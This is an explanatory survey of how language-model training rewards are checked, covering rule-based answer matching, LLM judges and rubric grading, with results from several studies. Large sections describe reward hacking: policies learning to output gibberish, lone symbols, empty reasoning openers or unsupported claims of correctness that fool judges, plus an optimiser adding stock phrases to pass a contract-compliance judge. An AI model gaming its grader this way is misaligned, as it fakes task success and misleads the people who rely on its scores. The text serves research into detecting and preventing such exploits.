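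### What the policy fails to learn

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical variant on 5,000 hard questions, with eight attempts at each, and had language models recheck the rewards afterwards. At a typical step, about 20% of attempts were correct answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts at about half of the questions, but the language models judged all eight wrong for only 35%. On about 15% of questions, therefore, the policy had answered correctly at least once but learned nothing because all eight rewards were zero.

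These figures are probably too high for ordinary questions. The team chose questions with low pass rates, and a question can have a low pass rate because the checker keeps rejecting correct answers to it. Any developer who uses a checker's verdicts to select hard questions will also select some easy ones that the checker graded wrongly.

The policy can avoid some false negatives by changing how it writes. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to box their answers because Math-Verify looks for a box, which is harmless and possibly useful. But if the reference is a phrase whose equivalents no rule can recognize, the policy has to guess the exact wording.

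Developers often leave questions with hard-to-check answers out of both training and evaluation. The checker then makes fewer mistakes, but on a narrower set of problems. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on the hard-to-check ones. A benchmark filtered in the same way won't reveal this weakness, because it leaves out those questions.

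### Where matching stops working

Rule-based matching needs an answer short enough to extract, an agreed format, and a trusted answer key. Competition mathematics meets these conditions largely by design, since its organisers also have to grade thousands of answers quickly.

General science often fails the second condition. An answer may come with units, so that 3 hours and 180 minutes are both right, or it may be a short description. Developers can add rules for converting hours to minutes or joules to calories, but each new subject needs its own rules. In Huang and colleagues' test, the checkers recognised fewer of the right answers to science questions, about half or less, but didn't start accepting wrong ones. Training on these questions with Math-Verify still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

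Many tasks, such as writing a good summary, repairing a program or replying politely to a complaint, have no reference answer to match. Matching works for an agent's task only if the task produces a factual answer. An agent asked to find the price of the cheapest flight can be checked this way, although the reference answer is out of date as soon as the price changes. Matching can't check whether the agent booked the flight, because the result of a booking is a change in the airline's records.

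### A second check on rejected answers

The answers a rule accepts are nearly always correct, so developers can have a language model recheck only the ones it rejects. Xu and colleagues built a small model, TinyV, to do this. Gupta and Joshi put its benefit at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. The largest improvement, up to 10%, was on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues assembled from questions whose answers are hard to check.

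The hybrid checker of Huang and colleagues works the same way, using Math-Verify as the rule and passing the answers it rejects to a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% over six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the hybrid and 55.0% when trained with the rule alone, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. For the general science questions, where the rule misses more correct answers, training with a hybrid that used a different model gave a score of 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, 3.6 points higher than training with the rule alone.

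The second model brings back the risk of false positives that the rule avoided. Its task is also harder than the rule's, because most of the answers it receives are wrong. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. Huang and colleagues found that a policy learned to exploit one of the models they used in this role.

A more accurate verifier doesn't guarantee much better training either. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained verifier, classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

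Cai and colleagues also tried TinyV, with less encouraging results. They used it to recheck a random tenth of the rejected answers and rewarded those it accepted. The table gives the average accuracy over six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Policy | Before training | Rule | Rule and recheck | Rule, recheck and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
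| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Three of the four policies did worse with rechecking alone than with the plain rule, possibly because rechecking a tenth of the rejections recovers few of the missed successes and TinyV's mistakes cancel the benefit. Xu and colleagues sent every rejected answer to TinyV, but the studies also differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

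### Correcting for the misses

The last column of the table covers the version of Cai and colleagues' correction that needs only the false negative rate. This version replaces GRPO's advantages with two fixed weights. If the rule rejects 20% of correct answers, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. The average weight for a correct answer is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong answer that the rule always rejects gets −0.8. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct answers more likely because the probabilities add up to one.

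All four policies scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher with the correction than with the rule alone, though Gupta and Joshi give a slightly wider range. The correction takes little extra computation, with around 8,000 calls to TinyV in the run with the smallest Qwen model.

It is less clear that the estimated error rate is responsible. The two weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0, each minus 0.8. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, subtracting a constant does not change the average update in the idealised theory, so the corrected and uncorrected rewards should push the policy in the same direction.

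In practice, the correction also removes GRPO's comparison within the group. If the rule rejects all eight attempts, GRPO's advantages are zero, but the correction gives each attempt −0.8 and pushes the policy away from all of them. This change alone could explain the benefit. Performance barely changed when Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong estimates of the false negative rate, ranging from 10% to 30% when the true rate was 20%. Replacing the estimate with an arbitrary constant would help settle the question.

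The correction also assumes that the rule misses correct answers at random, whereas real checkers tend to reject correct answers in particular formats. In a simulation where the rule missed correct answers much more often in some formats than in others, training with the correction still averaged 31.9%, compared with 17.6% without it.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Some methods use a reference answer without a checker. After the policy has written its reasoning, the training program replaces the policy's own answer with the reference and calculates the probability the policy assigns to it. If the reasoning leads to the right answer, this probability should be high.

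VeriFree, one of the methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey, uses the probability of the whole reference answer as the reward. When there is only one correct answer, this equals the conditional expectation of an exact-match reward, which is the average score the policy would get from string comparison if it answered many times after the same reasoning. This removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, but is just as strict about how the answer is written. In the treasure problem, a policy that has reasoned correctly might write the fraction 60% of the time and the decimal 40% of the time. If the reference is the fraction, its reward would be 0.6, even though both answers are correct. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

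The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (short pieces of text), so it shrinks quickly with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35. A method called RLPR averages the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions RLPR's reward ranks a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model used as a verifier. Correct paraphrases of the reference still receive too little reward.

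Both methods can therefore use questions whose answers are too hard to check by rule, but somebody still has to supply a trusted answer to each question. They also work best when that answer is nearly the only good one. If a question has a hundred equally good answers, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over them gives the reference answer a probability of only 1%.

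## A language model as judge of answers

Huang and colleagues gave a small reasoning model the angle that a rule had rejected because it was written as 45° instead of π/4. The model converted the degrees to radians and accepted the answer. Developers use judges like this for questions whose correct answers can take too many forms for rules to cover. But a judge has to read whatever text the policy gives it, and judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer.

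### How a judge compares two answers

The judge's prompt contains the reference answer, the policy's answer and sometimes the question. In Huang and colleagues' basic version, the prompt instructs the judge to output 1 if the two answers are mathematically equivalent, and 0 if they aren't or if the policy's answer is nonsense. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem. A program extracts the verdict from the judge's output and uses it as the reward.

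Equivalence isn't always the right test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, point out that if the task is to simplify an expression, an equivalent but unsimplified expression is wrong. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, giving one of them is enough. A judge needs to see the question to apply either exception, but Huang and colleagues left the question out for untrained judges because including it made them more likely to overthink.

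The code around the judge also affects the reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give the judge the contents of the last answer box or, if there is no box, the last 1,000 characters of the policy's output. A policy that leaves out the box can therefore show the judge almost any text. Their program counts a judge response with no readable verdict as a rejection.

A different default can hide a judge's failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that silently recorded 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read a judge's rating. An optimiser rewriting the judge's prompt deleted the scoring criteria, and the judge then produced no readable ratings. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to them than the working judge's scores. The system therefore selected the broken prompt as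 the best.

A *generative* judge writes text that ends in a verdict, usually after some reasoning. A *discriminative* judge, in the strict sense, is a classifier that outputs a score, such as the probability that the answer is correct. Developers can use the score directly or turn it into a yes or no with a threshold. Huang and colleagues use the term more loosely for xVerify, a family of models that write "correct" or "incorrect" without reasoning first. These models write no intermediate text that the policy's answer could influence.

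### What judges gain over rules

On the hardest mathematics set in Huang and colleagues' test, the rule-based checker Math-Verify recognised 88% of the correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained for this task, general-verifier, recognised 96% on its own and 98% when it rechecked only the answers that the rule had rejected. In both cases, about 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. A reasoning model of the same size without this training recognised only 72% on its own. Huang and colleagues found that small models can overthink easy comparisons.

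A judge's performance also varies by subject. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,989 university- or competition-level questions in mathematics, chemistry, biology and physics. The model QwQ-32B answered all of them, and human annotators decided which answers were correct. The table compares xVerify-8B-I, which was trained to check answers, with Qwen3-14B, a general model. Both saw the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens. All figures are percentages.

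| Subject | xVerify-8B-I accuracy | xVerify-8B-I recall | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6 | 55.8 | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Chemistry | 96.3 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 95.9 |
| Biology | 89.2 | 91.1 | 84.3 | 92.9 |
| Physics | 92.6 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 98.5 |

The trained judge is more accurate in chemistry and biology, and the general one in mathematics and physics. In mathematics, xVerify-8B-I marked just over half of the correct answers as correct. Qwen3-14B had the highest overall accuracy in this setting, at 91.1%, just ahead of the best xVerify model at 90.9%, although Li and colleagues conclude that specialised judges are more accurate. The comparison may favour xVerify, because every judge used the prompt that xVerify's developers wrote for their own models.

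The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models also need caution. They are exactly swapped between the paper's tables for short and long outputs, which suggests an error in one of the tables. VerifyBench includes no rule-based checker, so it can't measure how much judges improve on rules.

Liu and colleagues built a similarly named test set, VerifierBench. They started with over 1.3 million answers from more than 50 models and had three general Qwen2.5 models judge them. They discarded an answer as too easy if all three agreed on it. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts, and human annotators examined the answers on which its verdicts differed. The test set has a third label, "invalid", for cases such as truncated answers, refusals and faulty questions, because marking these wrong would misrepresent the model's ability.

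This procedure concentrates effort on hard comparisons, but it can miss mistakes that the judges share. If all three Qwen models accept the same wrong answer, the procedure drops it. For some mathematics sets, Math-Verify also voted, which reduces the problem there. Liu and colleagues also left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with an unclear tolerance, so a high score on VerifierBench is little evidence that a judge can handle those.

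### When reward and accuracy part

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, before using it for training. The fine-tuning data were about 20,000 of the model's own outputs whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that the rule-based check had rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

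They then used the judge to recheck rejected answers while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o separately graded a sample of answers to estimate the policy's true accuracy. The reward and this estimate stayed close until about step 450. The reward then jumped, and the estimated accuracy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge used in training accepted as correct.

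Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% over the six mathematics benchmarks, barely better than training with the rule alone and 1.7 points worse than training with the rule plus the judge that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the judge therefore led to a worse policy, even though it made the judge more accurate. On another mathematics set, the reward and the estimate diverged at around step 400. On general science questions they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its score before training.

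*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a similar collapse, in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs ended up as empty openers, phrases that announce reasoning but have none after them. Li et al., in a paper other than *VerifyBench*, trained with ten random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

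### Why accuracy on a fixed set misleads

A judge's test set usually consists of answers from models that have never trained against that judge, and almost all of these answers are real attempts at the problem. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from an untrained policy and found 19 that matched any of 14 known ways to fool judges. A judge that accepted all 19 would lose about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on this sample. If training made one of these patterns the policy's usual answer, the same judge would be wrong nearly every time.

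Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct judged answers with 96.7% accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong answers. Yet on 90% of problems, the model accepted one particular response that claimed to be correct but gave no answer.

Developers can instead test a judge on text designed to fool it. Huang and colleagues did this on 471 problems with 13 kinds of non-answer, including stray symbols, gibberish and false claims of authority. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but a large judge could still be fooled. The general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 1.2% of these non-answers on average, while its mathematical variant of the same size accepted 12.0%.

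An average over many similar strings can also understate the risk, because a policy needs only one string that works to exploit the judge. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of the stray symbols in this test, but Lyu and colleagues found that it accepted the most common one on 69% of problems.

Even these tests don't predict which flaws a policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues' judge accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.6% afterwards. Yet the policy exploited gibberish with the fine-tuned judge and showed no sign of exploiting the original. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues looked for an explanation that would also predict the outcome.

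### Exposure

Training can reinforce a non-answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewarded responses it should produce at each training step, given the policy and the judge at the start:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

*Propensity* is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern. The false-positive rate here is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern.

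Suppose a step has 256 responses. If 2% of them show a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. If another pattern appears in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The policy collects rewards for the first pattern almost three times as fast, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

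To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues needed policies that produced these patterns more often, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training set. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that each pattern appeared at every percentage and its frequency didn't depend on how often judges accepted it.

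They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine more tested three other judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward. The team counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong outputs that showed the pattern and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

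Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The second column below shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited pattern highest. The third shows the chance that each measure scored an exploited pattern higher than an unexploited one in the 24 core runs. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure before training | First exploited pattern | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
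| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate scores well in the last column because it rules out the many patterns that a judge almost never accepts. It is worse at predicting which of the remaining patterns the policy will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The separation for the judge's accuracy is below 0.5, so the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more.

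Patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they counted as exploited. If exploitation takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the time until exploitation starts, and the timings closely fitted this prediction. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the 36 runs.

Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' puzzling result. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the original and fine-tuned versions of that judge. The fine-tuned version accepted two of the most dangerous patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

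### Two patterns at a time

In the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues planted far more non-answers than ordinary fine-tuning data would contain. They therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or propensity, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

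One of these runs closely resembled the worked example, with exposures of 3.33 and 1.35. The policy exploited the more common pattern at step 60 and never exploited the other. In a repeat with exposures of 3.37 and 0.89, the policy exploited the more common pattern at step 50 and the other at step 70. By step 300, the less common pattern had replaced the more common one.

GRPO replaces the first pattern because it compares each response with the others in its group. Once most responses in a group show that pattern, the group's mean reward is close to the rate at which the judge accepts it. A pattern that the judge accepts more often then earns a positive advantage on average, if the policy still produces it. Exposure at the start predicts which pattern comes first, but not which one a long run will end with.

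### Hard problems

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts before fine-tuning, compared with five to seven for easy problems. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% to easy ones. An accepted non-answer therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

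A pattern also has to receive more reward than the policy's other responses. A pattern that a judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than an ordinary attempt at a hard problem but slightly worse than an ordinary attempt at an easy one. Lyu and colleagues tried a second score that accounts for this, and its separation in the core runs was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. They caution that their hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

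Removing hard problems would reduce the risk of exploitation, but it would also remove much of the benefit of training, because a policy has the most left to learn on those problems.

### What exposure can't predict

The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Larger policies may find other patterns, and researchers can't calculate exposure for a pattern they haven't thought to look for.

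Because the patterns were planted, the experiment also doesn't show how exploitation starts naturally. Without them, the highest possible exposure was below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that a policy exploited first, and the control runs showed no exploitation. Huang and colleagues planted nothing, yet their policy found two patterns. Their policy was larger, produced 8,192 responses per step instead of 256, and trained for longer, so it had far more chances to produce a rare pattern. A short test with a small policy may therefore miss loopholes that a full training run would find.

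### Tuning a judge on a few examples

The experiments above concern short answers with a reference. Wahi describes a related problem in a system where a judge rates the code quality of source directories from 1 to 5. Each directory has roughly ten to fifty files. An optimiser rewrites the judge's prompt and keeps versions that agree better with reference ratings.

With a prompt tuned on 15 directories, the judge gave exactly the reference rating for 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it did so for 51.9%, not far above the original prompt's 46.3%. If the full set includes the 15 and the judge still matched 12 of them, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

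The change in labels may explain part of the drop. Senior engineers rated the first 15 directories, but a model calibrated on their ratings rated the other 39, so some disagreements may be that model's mistakes. Even so, 15 examples are too few to show that a judge will work on other code, especially after an optimiser has selected the prompt for its score on those examples.

Wahi also reports exploitation that is harder to notice than gibberish. In a suite of compliance checks on contracts, a judge compared an agent's explanation with a person's written reasons. An optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with stock phrases that made the judge more likely to pass it. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. The optimiser exploited the judge's bias much as reinforcement learning can, although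 it changed only the prompt and not the model's weights.

### Hardening a judge on known errors

The most direct response to a flawed judge is to train it on its mistakes. To train CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues had experts on their team review 5,000 labelled answers and record why judges had got them wrong. The team grouped the reasons into more than 20 kinds of error and wrote templates for new training examples of each kind. To reduce false negatives, they also generated equivalent versions of formulas and checked them with symbolic algebra. They varied the wording of the prompts so that CompassVerifier wouldn't depend on one set of instructions.

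This can fix errors that people have found, but a policy trained against the new judge can learn to exploit others. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the first pattern the policy had exploited, then repeated the training. The policy exploited a different pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Blocking one string at a time delays exploitation only briefly if the judge has several comparable flaws.

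A judge's release date is a poor guide to its flaws, though a newer judge may have fewer. Lyu and colleagues' tests included two Qwen judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of the 14 strings on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of them on more than 1.5%. A new search might still find other strings that Qwen3.8-27B accepts.

### Judges that answer directly

Discriminative judges have done better in these tests. The smallest xVerify model accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy using a larger xVerify model to recheck answers that the rule-based check rejected. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate, and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at step 550 without a collapse.

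Huang and colleagues suggest that a generative judge is easier to fool because the policy's answer can influence the judge's reasoning before it gives a verdict. They also suggest that training a judge only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant wording. Their experiments don't separate these explanations, since xVerify differs from the other judges in both its training data and how it answers.

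A judge may be less accurate when it scores an answer without first writing its reasons. In Wahi's code-quality test, requiring reasons before the score raised agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%, with no other change to the criteria. Another drawback is xVerify-8B-I's low recall in mathematics, which means it rejects many correct answers. This matters less if the judge only rechecks answers that a rule has rejected, because the rule has already accepted many of the correct ones.

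### Finer scores

A judge can also give a finer score than yes or no. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate an attempt on a 20-level scale. They average the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single rating it would write. If the model gives a 60% probability to level 15 and 40% to level 16, the score is 15.4.

Averaging the scores removes ties. An ordinary judge gave equal scores to 26.7% of the pairs of attempts it compared at command-line tasks, while the averaged scores never tied. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared the same correct and failed attempts 100 times. The ordinary judge scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. With averaging, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and the failed one 23 times. Averaging therefore picked the correct attempt more often, but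 it also turned some ties into mistakes. In GRPO, two attempts with equal rewards get the same advantage, while a mistaken preference pushes the policy towards the worse attempt.

Kwok and colleagues also used the score to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, adding it to the usual reward for a correct final answer. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the policy learns nothing from the usual reward, but the judge can still score some of the reasoning higher. The policy reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in these groups tiny differences in the judge's score produce advantages as large as big differences would, whether or not those differences reflect better reasoning.

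Faster learning doesn't show that the finer score is harder to exploit. Kwok and colleagues also average repeated ratings, which reduces random variation but, as they note, leaves the judge's bias unchanged. If a judge consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, more ratings will only measure that preference more precisely.

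## Grading open-ended answers by rubric

Two good replies to the same medical question often differ in wording and may cover different points, so matching a reply against a single reference is a poor test of quality. A rubric replaces the reference with a list of criteria, such as "advises the user to see a doctor" or "lists at least three symptoms". A judge marks whether the reply meets each criterion, and a formula turns the marks into a reward.

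### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write the criteria by hand. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese clinical cases. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. A judge decides whether each criterion applies to an answer. For each one that applies, the answer gains up to 10 points, or loses up to 10 if the criterion describes a fault, so an answer with enough faults gets a negative score.

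A language model can also write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini to turn reference answers into rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The models wrote seven or eight criteria per question on average and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely mistake).

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion and a program takes the weighted average. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, but its rating doesn't show which criteria the answer met.

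Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula that also covers faults:

reward = (weight of good points present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

The formula ignores the minus signs on faults, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

### A question about bicarbonate

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

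The table shows the question's rubric applied to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq from the patient's data, calls the acidosis severe and recommends the full dose. Answer B recommends 150 mEq in two sentences and explains that a faster correction would be dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | not met | met |
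| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | 3 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | met | not met |
| Reads the blood values as severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | not met | not met |
| Fault: omits the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | fault present | fault avoided |
| **Reward** | | 8/23 = 0.35 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

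A careful judge gives B the higher reward. But A meets half of each of two further criteria. It shows the steps to 780 mEq but doesn't give the safer dose, and it calls the acidosis severe but doesn't urge caution. A lenient judge that credits A with both criteria gives it 13/23, or 0.57, and training then favours the answer with the risky dose. A better judge would correct these wrong verdicts.

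Suppose a third answer meets every criterion but also invents an interaction with another drug. It gets the full reward of 1 even if the judge makes no mistakes, because no criterion covers the invented claim. Fixing this specification error requires changing the rubric.

### Gains over a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one comparison, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

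| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a plain rating, giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by about eight points, and so did giving it a rubric written without a reference. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric clearly beat the rating against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Rubrics helped more when whoever wrote them had expert knowledge to draw on. A model given a good reference answer wrote criteria about as useful as those the physicians wrote.

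Rubrics also made judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues had models of different sizes choose between an approved answer to a health question and a deliberately worsened version. All of them picked the approved answer more often with the rubric, and the smallest models improved most. Smaller judges are useful because the judge has to grade every attempt in training, and they need less compute to do it.

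The HealthBench gains may partly reflect errors by the judge, because GPT-4o-mini also judged the evaluation answers. A policy that had learned what this judge wrongly accepts would still score higher in the evaluation. This objection applies much less to GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions. On that benchmark, the rubric-trained policy had a relative improvement of up to 7% over one trained on plain ratings.

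Rubrics can also supplement an exact check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer misses.

### A weak judge and a panel of three

Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the same company as Gunjal and colleagues, tested how much such gains depend on the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

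Before training, they compared each judge's marks with the panel's majority vote. The figures are percentages of all marks.

| Judge and subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

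The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but as shares of all marks they don't give J.

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human experts only modestly less than the panel's members did. On a separate set of answers that experts had marked, it scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science on a 100-point measure of agreement, while the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The gap became large when the judges were used in training.

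To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, repeating this every 25 training steps. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits, weighted by the criteria's importance, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

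The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had stalled, so this share rose partly because the policy was collecting more undeserved credit, not merely because it was running out of real improvements. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

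The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts, as the lenient judge did with answer A. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required support. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a loosely matching topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. However, this classification relies on explanations from GPT-5.4, a member of the panel.

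Much of what the policy has to learn is which criteria the rubric contains. When the untrained policy could read the medical rubric before answering, the panel gave it 0.75. Without the rubric it got 0.25, and training with the weak judge raised this to at most 0.38.

Mahmoud and colleagues used this difference to decide when to stop training. They generated answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the policy assigned to those answers without it. In all four main runs, this probability, relative to its value with the rubric in view, peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop.

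### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

The same three panel models also compared the untrained policy's answers with those of the medical policy trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

More accurate grading can't resolve this conflict. The strong judge still made some mistakes, but the panel also preferred the trained policy when it graded by the rubric. Training on the panel's rubric grades would therefore have favoured answers that the panel considered worse overall.

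Without the rubric, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

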